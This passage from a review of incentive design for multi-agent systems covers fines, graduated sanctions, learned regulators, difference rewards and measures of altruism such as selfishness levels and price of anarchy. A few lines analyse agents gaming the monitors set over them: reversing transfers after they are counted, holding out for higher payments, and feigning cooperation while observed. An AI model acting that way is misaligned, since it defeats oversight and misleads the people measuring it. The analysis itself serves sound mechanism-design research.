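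Han and colleagues found that welfare often peaked below the largest incentive, because larger incentives brought more cooperation but cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. With the inefficient reward, welfare peaked at a payment of about 1.2, when roughly half the population cooperated. With a punishment that took 3 units from its target for each unit spent, welfare peaked at a penalty of about 1.6, when roughly 80 percent cooperated.

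*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* explains much of this pattern mathematically. When agents respond strongly to differences in payoff, the best incentive is either zero or close to the amount that just offsets the gain from defecting. In a large population that plays the public goods game in groups of four, that amount is about 0.6 per token, the same as the deterrence threshold. A smaller incentive changes behaviour little, and with a larger one the institution pays extra for cooperation it would have had anyway.

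The best amount of punishment was often zero. The researchers found a case where it wasn't by using a game in which cooperating produced 25 times what it cost. They also derived a formula for when reward beats punishment. By this formula, in a population of 100, a reward does at least as well as an equally efficient punishment of the same strength unless the institution wastes more than about nine tenths of what it spends.

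These results are strong evidence against punishments that destroy value, such as suspending an agent that could have done useful work, but they apply much less to fines. Both models treat a penalty as a pure loss, but an authority can return a fine to the group, so the only loss is the cost of detecting the violation and collecting the money. Agents in the models also learn by imitation and keep trying defection at random, so there are always some to punish. Agents that work out the consequences in advance would comply if the fine were large enough, and so never pay it.

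### Finding the right amount

An authority that knows what agents gain from a violation can calculate how large the penalty must be. Without that knowledge, it can start with a low penalty and increase it for repeat offenders. Long-lasting human institutions often use such graduated sanctions. *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions* (Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues) tests them in a simulated game where the only available sanction also hurts the group.

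In their game, 90 agents try to get through 60 levels, each guarded by an enemy. An agent can attack, defend or hide. Hiding is safest for the individual, but the group loses if too many agents do it. After each victory, the survivors share out weapons, shields and potions. They also elect a chair and vote on a contract that states when an agent must fight. The chair can punish agents that break the contract by excluding them from the shared equipment for several levels, but this leaves them poorly equipped and of little use in the next fight.

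The researchers compared three ways to set the length of an exclusion, running the simulation 30 times for each setting:

- **Fixed:** every exclusion has the same length. The group got furthest with exclusions of four levels. With seven or more, it did about as badly as with no sanctions.
- **Dynamic:** the chair lengthens the exclusion by one level for unusually healthy offenders and shortens it by one for unusually weak ones. This worked better than fixed exclusions when the starting length was too short, but it also failed when that length was too long.
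- **Graduated:** each repeat offence adds one level, up to a maximum. Results improved as the maximum rose to five and then levelled off.

These results for fixed and graduated sanctions come from runs in which a new chair upheld the old chair's sanctions. When new chairs cancelled those sanctions, fixed exclusions worked best at two levels, and long exclusions did less damage because offenders rarely served them in full.

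Blackledge and colleagues found that all three methods did equally well at the best exclusion length. The advantage of graduated sanctions was that setting the maximum too high did no harm, because few agents reached a five-level exclusion. An agent had to serve exclusions of one, two, three and four levels first, with access to equipment in between. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that graduated sanctions are the best strategy.

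Graduated penalties have a weakness that this simulation did not test. If the first penalty is smaller than the gain from an offence, a selfish agent profits from its first offence. An agent that can return under a new name will always be treated as a first offender, so the method needs agents to keep the same identity.

### Regulators that learn

A regulator can also learn the right amount from experience. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman trained one with reinforcement learning. Five selfish agents drew on a shared resource that grew back more slowly when little was left, and stopped growing if they used it up. The regulator observed how much remained and how well regrowth had kept pace with consumption, but had no information about the agents' motives. It then set a limit on how much each agent could take at a time and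 a multiplier that raised or lowered the fine for exceeding it. Its reward was the agents' total consumption, so it had to preserve the resource without restricting them more than necessary.

The researchers varied how often the regulator could change the rule. Each run lasted at most 1,000 steps, with one agent acting at each step. A regulator that could act every 50 steps had up to 20 chances to correct the limit, and total consumption reached about 600,000 units. A regulator that could act every 500 steps had only two chances, and consumption never reached the levels seen with regulators that acted every 50 or 100 steps. But after about 4,000 training runs, consumption under the regulator that acted most often fell by about a third. The researchers think this was due to a fault in the learning process.

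Cheang and colleagues also fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator choose only the limit. The two harsher settings led to higher consumption than the two milder ones. This may be because these agents have to discover the fine by paying it, and a large fine is easier to distinguish from other variations in their rewards. The deterrence condition does not capture this, because it assumes that agents already know the odds and the penalty. Letting the regulator adjust the multiplier brought no noticeable gain over a well-chosen fixed value. They tested nothing above 3, so their results don't show where harsher fines would stop helping.

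Helou applies a similar idea to subsidies. A principal wants an agent to take certain actions but doesn't know what they cost the agent. It first searches for the smallest payment that works. It offers a fixed amount for a while, observes how often the agent takes the action, and then raises or lowers the offer. In the public goods game, a principal might offer 0.5 per token and see no contributions, then offer 0.75 and see full contributions. It would then try 0.625 and keep halving the interval until the offer was close to the minimum of 0.6. The principal then uses these payments to steer the agent while learning which actions are worth paying for.

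Helou proved that the average welfare lost under this method shrinks towards zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent learns to respond nearly as well as possible to the payments, which excludes an agent that keeps refusing good offers to raise the payment. An agent that rejects 0.7 per token gives up only 0.1 each time, and could recover the loss quickly if the principal responded by offering 0.9.

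Helou's simulation tested a flat subsidy, which is simpler than the two-phase method. An agent that wanted to reach a goal quickly could take a fast, polluting route or a slower detour that removed pollution. Subsidizing the detour reduced pollution and raised welfare. The simulation had only one agent and one principal, so it doesn't show whether the search would work among many agents that learn at the same time and affect one another's payoffs.

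### Wrongful penalties and hollow compliance

Because false alarms weaken deterrence, they raise the fine an authority needs. If it penalises a compliant agent with probability q, the condition becomes

(p − q) × F ≥ gain from the violation

If a monitor catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of lawful actions, the smallest fine that deters an agent from keeping all 10 tokens rises from 6 to 7.5, and a compliant agent loses 0.75 per round on average. If the monitor wrongly flags 50 percent of lawful actions, the fine must be 15. A compliant agent then loses 7.5 on average and ends with 8.5 tokens, less than the 10 it would have had with no enforcement.

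If the authority keeps the fines, compliant agents in this game end up worse off than with no enforcement once the false-alarm rate exceeds half the detection rate. Returning the fines protects agents on average, but not the individual agent that pays. An appeal process would reduce the error rate, but its cost has to come out of the same 24 tokens. Blackledge and colleagues mention possible errors and appeals as a reason to start with small sanctions. They also note that unfair sanctions can damage cooperation among people, which a calculation based on payoffs alone would not predict.

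A monitor can also count every transfer correctly and still measure the wrong thing, for example when an agent reverses its transfer after the count. If the reversal costs 0.1 per token, a selfish agent prefers it to contributing honestly, which costs 0.6. Raising the fine or the reward doesn't help, because an agent that reverses its transfer avoids the fine and collects the reward just as an honest agent does. The authority has to detect the reversal or make it cost more than 0.6 per token.

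The incentives in these experiments have similar gaps. One of Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts charges an agent for eating an apple that has fewer than four others nearby, since apples grow back faster in clusters. Agents could comply fully and still eat from the denser clusters faster than the apples grow back. Helou's subsidy rewards the detour whether or not any pollution remains. It roughly covers what the agent loses by taking the detour, but a larger subsidy could make detours profitable even after the pollution was gone.

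## How can concern for others be written into an agent's objective?

An agent that responds only to fines and rewards will reverse its transfer after transfers are counted if nobody can catch it. An agent whose objective includes the others' payoffs has less reason to, because the reversal lowers those payoffs. The designer has to express this concern for others as a formula, and the choice of formula determines what the agent must know about the others and what it does when one of them fails to return the favour.

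### A weighted sum of everyone's payoffs

Hogg and Jennings started from Harsanyi's weighted sum, which multiplies each individual's utility by a weight and adds up the results. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Their agents use one weight for their own utility and another for everyone else's, and choose the action with the highest score:

score = own weight × own utility + social weight × (sum of the others' estimated utilities)

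Hogg and Jennings named five attitudes, each with its own pair of weights. In the four-agent public goods game, an agent that contributes a token loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total, so contributing has a different score under each attitude.

| Attitude | Own weight | Social weight | Change in score per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
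| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.75 |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 | +1.2 |

An agent with a selfish tendency gives some weight to others' welfare, but too little to stop it from free riding in this game.

To calculate the score, an agent must predict how each action affects the others and how much they value the effect. Both are obvious in the public goods game, but a fireboss that wants to borrow a bulldozer has to estimate how likely a fire is in the lender's region, how much land the lender would lose without the bulldozer, and whether the lender will agree.

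The utilities must share a scale, as in any sum of payoffs, and Hogg and Jennings assumed that they do. If one fireboss reported its losses in acres and the others used hectares, its losses would count about two and a half times as much. A selfish agent that reports its own utility can also exaggerate its needs to get more help.

### Five attitudes to fighting fires

Hogg and Jennings gave each of their six firebosses one, two or three bulldozers. Three was the most any fire required. Each run had between two and six fires, and the researchers averaged the results over 12 runs.

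When all six firebosses had the same attitude, the balanced groups lost the least land. Groups with a social tendency generally did well too, selfless groups did worse, and groups with either of the two selfish attitudes did worst. Selfish firebosses wasted time asking for bulldozers that nobody would lend. Selfless firebosses never asked for help, so they went without bulldozers that others could have spared. The differences shrank when bulldozers were plentiful.

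Hogg and Jennings also tracked a single fireboss from each group. When bulldozers were scarce, the one with a social tendency did very badly, although its group did well. They suggest that such agents often asked for help and were refused, which delayed the firefighting. The result is hard to explain this way, because all six agents in the group had the same attitude and the delays should have worsened the group's total too. With only 12 runs, the result may depend on where the fires happened to start.

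The researchers then tested whether selfish agents could exploit caring ones. They made 25, 50 or 75 percent of the firebosses selfish and the rest either balanced or selfless. Both kinds of caring agent lost more land as the selfish share grew, but the selfless agents' losses grew faster because they lent bulldozers whenever they could, whereas balanced agents kept any they needed. Concern for its own region protects a balanced agent here, but balanced agents are not protected in every game. In the public goods game, a balanced agent contributes all its tokens even if the other three keep theirs.

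A few selfish firebosses improved the results of the selfless groups because they borrowed bulldozers that the selfless agents would never have requested. The improvement disappeared as more selfish agents joined and fewer lenders remained.

No fixed attitude suited every situation, so Hogg and Jennings added a control program that adjusted a fireboss's weights during a run. The program used information about the fireboss's bulldozers, the weather, the severity of the fire and any earlier requests to set the social weight and choose which neighbours to ask and which to include in the calculation. Agents with this program lost less land than balanced or selfish ones at every level of resources, and in some cases the improvement was almost 50 percent. The changing weights explain only part of this improvement, since the program also saved time by shortening the calculation.

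Firebosses that learned from past replies which neighbours were likely to help did better still. They also became more selective about whose utility they considered. Leaving a neighbour out of the calculation gives it a weight of zero, so an agent can stop caring about a neighbour that never helps. A single adaptive fireboss in a group of selfish ones gained little from learning, because it had nobody to borrow from.

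### Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes

A designer who wants agents to serve the group could reward each of them with the group's total. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) requires a good reward to be both "aligned" with the group's result and "learnable", meaning that an agent can readily see how its behaviour affects its reward. The group's total is perfectly aligned but can be very hard to learn from.

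In the public goods game, the group's total is 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed. An agent can change the total by 6 by switching between contributing everything and nothing, while the other three together can change it by 18. In a group of 100, the other 99 could change it by 594. An agent that learns by trial and error would struggle to tell whether its own contribution had done any good.

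A difference reward removes the part of the total that the agent did not cause:

difference reward = group's result − group's result if the agent had not acted

An agent that contributes 10 tokens raises the total by 6, so its difference reward is 6 whatever the others do. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the reward, so an agent that maximises the reward contributes them all. The reward stays aligned with the group's result because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so any change in that action changes both by the same amount.

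David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer called one version of the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* applies it to agents that each choose a night to visit a bar, and it filters out much of the "noise" from the other agents' choices. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer report that such rewards outperformed a shared team reward, and that new versions did better still, including one that compares an agent's action with its average action instead of with no action.

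The difference reward has to replace the agent's own payoff. If a selfish agent received it as a bonus, contributing a token would lower its own payoff by 0.6 and raise its bonus by 0.6, so it would be indifferent between contributing and keeping the token. A designer who controls the objective can replace the payoff, but an outside authority can usually only add to it. An agent that maximizes only the difference reward values everyone's tokens equally, as it would with a prosocial weight of 1. It therefore also needs payoffs that are comparable across agents, and a free rider can exploit it just as easily.

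A difference reward also requires working out what would have happened without the agent. This can still take less information than a shared reward. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) points out that a shared reward in a large computer network requires every router to receive the entire network's throughput at every step. With a difference reward, any traffic that a router cannot affect cancels out. But the designer needs a model of the network good enough to predict how the remaining traffic would have flowed without that router.

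Alignment does not guarantee that agents find the best outcome. Suppose the pot pays out only if at least two agents contribute everything. An agent that contributes its 10 tokens alone lowers the total from 40 to 30 and receives a difference reward of −10. No agent has a reason to contribute first, even though the total would rise to 52 if two agents contributed together and to 64 if all four did.

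Researchers have also applied this idea to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of models to solve mathematics problems together. A shared reward can encourage one model to free ride, so the method estimates each model's contribution by comparing the joint result with the result when that model is removed. Giving the models separate credit often improved their results, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

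### Disliking inequality

An agent with a difference reward or a fixed weight on others' payoffs contributes in the basic game no matter what the others do. Inequity aversion makes an agent's choice depend on how its payoff compares with theirs. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the model in 1999 to explain human behaviour in experiments:

objective = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

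Here rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, rⱼ is the payoff of another agent j, and N is the number of agents. The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind the others, and the second how far it is ahead. The weight α therefore works like envy and β like guilt.

Suppose the other three agents contribute everything. For each token the agent withholds, its payoff rises by 0.6 and each of the others loses 0.4, which puts the agent 1 token further ahead of each of them. Withholding changes its objective by 0.6 − β per token. The agent is indifferent when β is 0.6 and contributes when β is higher.

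If the other three keep everything, contributing a token lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.6 and leaves it 1 token further behind each of them. Its utility falls by 0.6 + α, so it has no reason to contribute. Four agents with β above 0.6 can settle on any equal contribution, from nothing to everything they have.

This also changes what happens when a selfish agent joins. Suppose the selfish agent keeps its tokens and two of the other three agents contribute everything. If the third withholds, it gets ahead of only those two, so its guilt term falls to two thirds of β. Withholding also reduces its envy, because its payoff is closer to the free rider's. Even with no envy, β would have to be at least 0.9 for it to keep contributing. If β is lower, all three inequity-averse agents stop contributing, and everyone ends with 10 tokens. They avoid earning 12 each while the free rider earns 22, but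 the group's total falls from 58 to 40.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave this motive to groups of five learning agents. The agents played the river-cleaning game Cleanup and Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and never return to an area that agents have picked bare. The agents could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

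Rewards in these games arrive at different moments, so the researchers compared running totals that gave more weight to recent rewards. Standard learning agents failed to cooperate in either game. With the right kind of inequity aversion, agents did much better:

- **Guilt worked in Cleanup.** In groups where all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning let the others eat more apples, which reduced the cleaners' guilt. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, the benefit disappeared.
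- **Envy worked in Harvest.** A single agent that disliked being behind could keep the group from overharvesting by fining the agents that took too much. The fines destroyed a large share of what the group gained. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine for eating apples doesn't teach an agent to clean.

Part of the benefit came from timing. The damage from overharvesting appears long after an agent eats the apples, and learning agents struggle to connect such delayed effects to their causes. Being ahead of or behind others gives them an immediate signal.

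Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that other agents could easily exploit the guilty ones, and that guilt worked only when a large share of the group had it. Their best results came with a β of 0.05. This value can't be compared directly with the 0.6 that the public goods game requires, because the learning agents incurred the penalty again at every step.

### Aiming for a share

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how a person prefers to divide benefits between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle:

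angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent has a target angle, which represents a division of reward between itself and the others, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. A target of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that the division is equal, and 90° that the others get everything.

In the public goods game, four full contributors earn 16 each, which gives an angle of 45°. If one of them keeps its tokens, it earns 22 and the others earn 12, and its angle drops to about 29°. An agent with a target of 45° would gain 6 tokens by keeping its own but miss its target by about 16°, so it contributes if the penalty is more than about 0.37 per degree. However, four agents that keep everything also have equal payoffs and an angle of 45°, because the angle depends on how payoffs are divided and not on their total.

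McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play either Cleanup or HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when agents eat its last apple. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. The table gives the total reward per game and an equality score, which is 1 when every agent earns the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

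| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned high totals but divided them very unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the reward, some agents have to collect it, so most specialised in helping and a few in eating. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° avoided this inequality and had by far the highest total in Cleanup.

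McKee and colleagues attribute the mixed populations' advantage to their diversity. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage could come from the average target instead. At 45°, where they tested both kinds, the mixed populations earned only slightly more. In HarvestPatch, among mixed populations with a high average target, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median agent's reward, but they found no significant effect of spread in Cleanup.

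### Concern without access to others' rewards

All these formulas need the other agents' payoffs. A simulation can supply them, but companies have little reason to let a competitor's agent see their own agents' rewards. One solution is to base the motive on something visible. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of people play Cleanup. The groups succeeded when players could identify one another and track each other's contributions, and failed when players were anonymous. Learning agents showed the same difference when the researchers gave them an aversion to contributing less than their peers. This motive requires a record of how much each player cleaned, but not of what anyone earned.

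*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) keeps the earlier formulas but replaces the missing payoffs with estimates. Each agent learns from experience which events bring it reward. It then observes what happens to another agent and estimates what the same events would have been worth to itself. For example, an agent that has learned that apples are worth 1 point can credit another agent with 1 point for each apple the other agent eats.

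The researchers used the estimates in two ways. They added them to the agent's reward, as in earlier work, or left the reward alone and used them to decide how strongly the agent should reinforce each action. They also tested a "look-ahead", which credits another agent with the rewards it can soon expect as well as those it has already had. They trained each version eight times in three games. These are the results for five agents in Cleanup, where the benevolent agents value the average outcome of the others:

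| Agents | Total apples | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates guide reinforcement | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead in the reward | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced the most apples by splitting into eaters and cleaners, but the poorest cleaner earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards produced about 12 percent fewer apples but shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. They also outperformed inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards.

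The look-ahead probably explains much of the gap between the agents that used estimated rewards and those given true rewards, which had no look-ahead, so this comparison doesn't show that estimates are better. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor if others count only the apples it has eaten, although more will soon grow for it. The look-ahead corrects this mistake, and adding it roughly doubled the apples produced by inequity-averse agents that relied on estimates.

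In Escape Room, an agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three of the five agents pull it at once, each agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, and selfish agents earn 0. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead reached 17, but the same three agents lost a point every time. When Mohamed and colleagues gave a similar version of these agents a running record of who was ahead across games, the agents took turns at the lever. Every agent then gained points overall, but the total fell to about 13.

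The estimates worked less well in Commons Harvest, a seven-agent version of the Harvest problem. Benevolent agents that used them produced 416 points, twice as many as selfish agents did, while benevolent agents with the true rewards produced 657. One agent received about 560 of those 657 points. The researchers think the large fines in this game made it hard for agents to learn what smaller events were worth.

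The method hides only the rewards. During training, every agent still receives the observations and actions of all the others, which competing companies may be just as unwilling to share. When the researchers restricted each observation to a small window around the agent, the benevolent agents kept cooperating, but the inequity-averse agents stopped because the look-ahead gave inaccurate estimates of how agents in unfamiliar parts of the map would fare.

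Estimates based on an agent's own values will also be wrong when others value things differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in which two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples at 2 points instead of 1. The agents still cooperated, and they shared the return more evenly than agents with access to others' true rewards. But the two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, even though a larger share for them would have raised the total return. Access to the true rewards didn't lead to a larger share for them either. An agent that valued something other than apples would be a harder case, because the observer's own experience wouldn't reveal what that agent valued.

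### Inferring concern from behaviour

A designer may need to know what other agents value and how much they care about one another without access to their code. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate both from behaviour. They assume that an agent in a group of n maximises

own reward + λ/(n−1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

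A selfish agent has a λ of 0, and one that tries to harm others has a negative λ. An agent with a λ of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own. That is not enough to make it contribute in the four-agent game, where contributing a token lowers the agent's own reward by 0.6 and raises the others' average by only 0.4. Contributing becomes worthwhile when λ is above 1.5, which is the same as a prosocial weight of 0.5.

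Watching an agent in one group is usually not enough to identify λ. An agent that always contributes may care about the others, or it may value the act of contributing. The designer could tell which by moving it to a group that has no use for tokens, where it would stop contributing if it cared about the others but continue if it valued the act.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved a general version of this. If each agent appears in two groups whose behaviour differs enough, the observer can determine every λ exactly, and every agent's own rewards up to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough. The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, that each is equally altruistic towards all the others, and that they respond to one another almost optimally.

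A practical method estimated agents' altruism in randomly generated three-player games, using 200 recorded games from four agents in different combinations. Its error was 0.02, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error rose to 0.35 when the same number of recordings came from a single group. Two existing methods, which could use recordings from only one group, had errors of 0.86 and 3.31.

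A second test simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One was rewarded for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both, and all were indifferent or slightly hostile to their colleagues. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recordings, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. Raising the partner's altruism helped the remaining chef almost as much as it would have if the partner had known the chef's true rewards. With one of the existing methods, a more altruistic partner did not help the chef and sometimes made it worse off, because the method had misjudged the chef's rewards.

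The chefs were simulated agents that fitted the assumed formula, so the test shows that the method can recover λ when the formula is right, but not how well it would work on people or on agents that know someone is watching. A selfish agent that expects better treatment for appearing altruistic could contribute in every group while the designer collects the recordings, then stop.

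## How much concern for others is enough, and when does more make things worse?

In the four-agent public goods game, agents contribute once their prosocial weight exceeds 0.5. Other games require more concern or less. In some, extra concern keeps the group in a bad outcome or harms people outside it.

### The smallest sufficient share

Apt and Schäfer measure how much concern a game requires by adding a share α of social welfare to every agent's payoff:

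objective = own payoff + α × (sum of all payoffs)

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium is also a social optimum, an outcome with the highest possible total. To calculate it, start from the optimum and consider every deviation that would benefit the agent making it. Each deviation has an "appeal factor":

appeal factor = agent's gain ÷ group's loss

The share α must be at least the highest appeal factor. If a game has several optima, the designer can use the one that requires the smallest α. In the four-agent game, an agent that withholds a token gains 0.6 and lowers the group's total by 0.6, so the selfishness level is 1.

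This agrees with the prosocial weight of 0.5, because the sum of all payoffs includes the agent's own, so an agent with an α of 1 counts its own payoff twice and everyone else's once. Researchers have used at least three other formulas for altruism, and Apt and Schäfer show how to convert between them. The threshold for this game is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.33, depending on the formula, so a "level of altruism" means little unless the formula is given.

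For a public goods game with n agents and a multiplier m between 1 and n,

selfishness level = (1 − m/n) / (m − 1)

| Multiplier | Agents | Best total ÷ selfish total | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 1.6 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.64 |

Among the four-agent games, those in which selfishness wastes the most need the least concern for others to fix. With a multiplier of 3, selfish agents lose two thirds of what they could have had, yet a small share of social welfare is enough to make them contribute. Larger groups need more concern because each agent gets back less of its own contribution.

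In Apt and Schäfer's prisoner's dilemma for n agents, by contrast, the selfishness level falls as the group grows, because each act of cooperation helps more agents while the cooperator loses the same amount. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises each other agent's payoff by b, which gives a selfishness level of c / (b(n − 1) − c). If c is 1 and b is 2, the level is 1 for two agents and 0.2 for four.

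In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, but the agent that named it also gains a bonus and the other loses an amount equal to the bonus. Selfish agents undercut each other until both name 2. If both name 100, an agent that switches to 99 gains the bonus minus 1, while the total falls by 2, from 200 to 198. The selfishness level is the gain divided by this fall, or (bonus − 1) / 2, which is 0.5 for a bonus of 2 and 24.5 for a bonus of 50.

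### Games in which no finite share is enough

Suppose several agents each take a fraction of a shared resource, and each unit is worth less the more they take in total:

payoff = own fraction × (1 − total fraction taken)

The group does best when the agents together take half the resource. Suppose four agents each take an eighth. If one takes an extra 0.01, it gains 0.00365 and the group's total payoff falls by 0.0001, so the appeal factor, the gain divided by the loss, is 36.5. If it takes only an extra 0.001, the appeal factor is 374. As the extra amount gets smaller, the group's loss shrinks much faster than the agent's gain, so the appeal factor has no upper limit and the selfishness level is infinite.

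When the level is infinite, agents can't reach the exact optimum, but modest concern for others can still help a great deal. Four selfish agents in this game take 80 percent of the resource and get 64 percent of the best possible total. With an α of 1, they take about 62 percent and get about 95 percent of the best total.

Apt and Schäfer also found infinite levels in two standard models of competition between firms. In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices and the cheaper one makes all the sales. When both charge the price that maximises their joint profit, either can nearly double its profit by cutting its price very slightly. Because the cut barely changes the total profit, no finite share of that total outweighs the firm's gain.

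### One good equilibrium among several

A finite selfishness level guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is socially best. If the pot in the four-agent game pays out only when at least two agents contribute everything, the selfishness level is still 1, because everyone contributing everything is an equilibrium when α = 1. But an agent who contributes alone lowers both their own payoff and the group's total, so everyone contributing nothing remains an equilibrium however large α is.

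The price of anarchy measures this risk. It compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium:

price of anarchy = best possible total ÷ total in the worst equilibrium

When the price of anarchy is 1, every equilibrium is optimal. In the game with the threshold, it is 64 / 40, or 1.6, for any α. The price of stability is the same ratio calculated for the best equilibrium instead of the worst. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes it as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator can select the equilibrium. In this game, the price of stability falls to 1 when α is 1 or more.

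### How concern can make the worst equilibrium worse

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, calculated how altruism changes the price of anarchy in several classes of games. Most of these games involve costs, so the price is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. Each agent minimises

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost

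An agent with an α of 0 is completely selfish, and one with an α of 1 cares only about the total. The table gives the highest price of anarchy in each class when all agents have the same α and don't randomise their choices.

| Class of game | Selfish agents | Agents with altruism α | Complete altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing: the users of a facility split its cost | n | n / (1 − α) | no limit |
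| Linear congestion: delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users | 2.5 | (5 + 4α) / (2 + α) | 3 |
| Valid utility: agents choose resources with diminishing returns, and each earns at least what it adds to the total | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion where each agent picks one resource from the same list | 1.33 | 4 / (3 + α) | 1 |

Altruism therefore worsens the worst equilibrium in the first two classes, leaves it unchanged in the third and improves it in the fourth. The two congestion formulas for equally altruistic agents come from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues.

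An example by Chen and colleagues shows what goes wrong in linear congestion games. In the version with complete altruists, three agents each have their own main link and side link in a network. Each agent on a main link adds 2 to the delay of everyone using it, and each agent on a side link adds 1. An agent can use its own two links or detour over both of the other agents' main links and one of their side links. If all three use their own links, each has a delay of 3, for a total of 9. If all three detour, every main link carries two agents, and each agent has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, for a total of 27.

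Suppose all three agents are on detours and one considers returning to its own links. Two other agents are already using its main link and one is using its side link, so its delay would be 6 + 2 = 8. Returning would cut its own delay by 1 but add 1 to the others' combined delay, leaving the total delay at 27. A selfish agent returns because its own delay falls. This frees space on the other links, so the second agent can then cut its delay by 4 by returning, and the third by 7, which brings the total down to 9. A complete altruist has no reason to move first, because its own move wouldn't change the total.

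Complete altruists can get stuck at any outcome that no single agent can improve, even if several of them could improve it by moving together. Cost sharing has the same problem. Suppose four agents share a facility that costs 8, and another that costs 1 would serve them all. A selfish agent would leave to pay 1 instead of 2, and the others would follow. But the first agent to leave raises the group's total cost from 8 to 9, because the group now pays for both facilities. With an α of 0.5, this increase exactly cancels the agent's own saving, and with a higher α, the agent stays at the more expensive facility.

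Altruism improves the best equilibrium in both classes. Chen and colleagues proved that the price of stability in linear congestion games is at most 2 / (1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism α rises from 0 to 1. Concern for others can therefore help when something guides the agents to a good equilibrium, but it can do harm without that guidance.

Altruism helps in the class of games where each agent chooses a single resource. Suppose two agents can each use a server that takes 1 minute per user or one that always takes 2 minutes. Two selfish agents may both stay on the first server and wait 2 minutes each, since neither gains by leaving. An agent with any concern for the other moves to the second server, because its own wait stays the same and the other's falls to 1 minute. The improvement depends on agents making definite choices. If they choose servers at random, the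 price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2, however altruistic they are.

These figures describe the worst game in each class, so they don't predict how altruism will affect a typical network. Chen and colleagues left open which general properties of a game determine whether altruism helps or harms.

### Caring agents among selfish ones

A designer who controls only some of the agents can also make outcomes worse by making those agents altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied road traffic in which some vehicles, such as benevolent self-driving cars, consider the delay they impose on others, while the rest minimise their own travel time. Congestion can then be worse than if every vehicle were selfish, even though the equilibrium is optimal when every vehicle is altruistic.

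Brown's worst cases all involve three parallel routes, with some routes closed to some of the vehicles. Consider 60 caring cars and 60 selfish ones:

- **Route A**, open only to the caring cars, always takes 120 minutes.
- **Route B**, open to all, takes as many minutes as there are cars on it.
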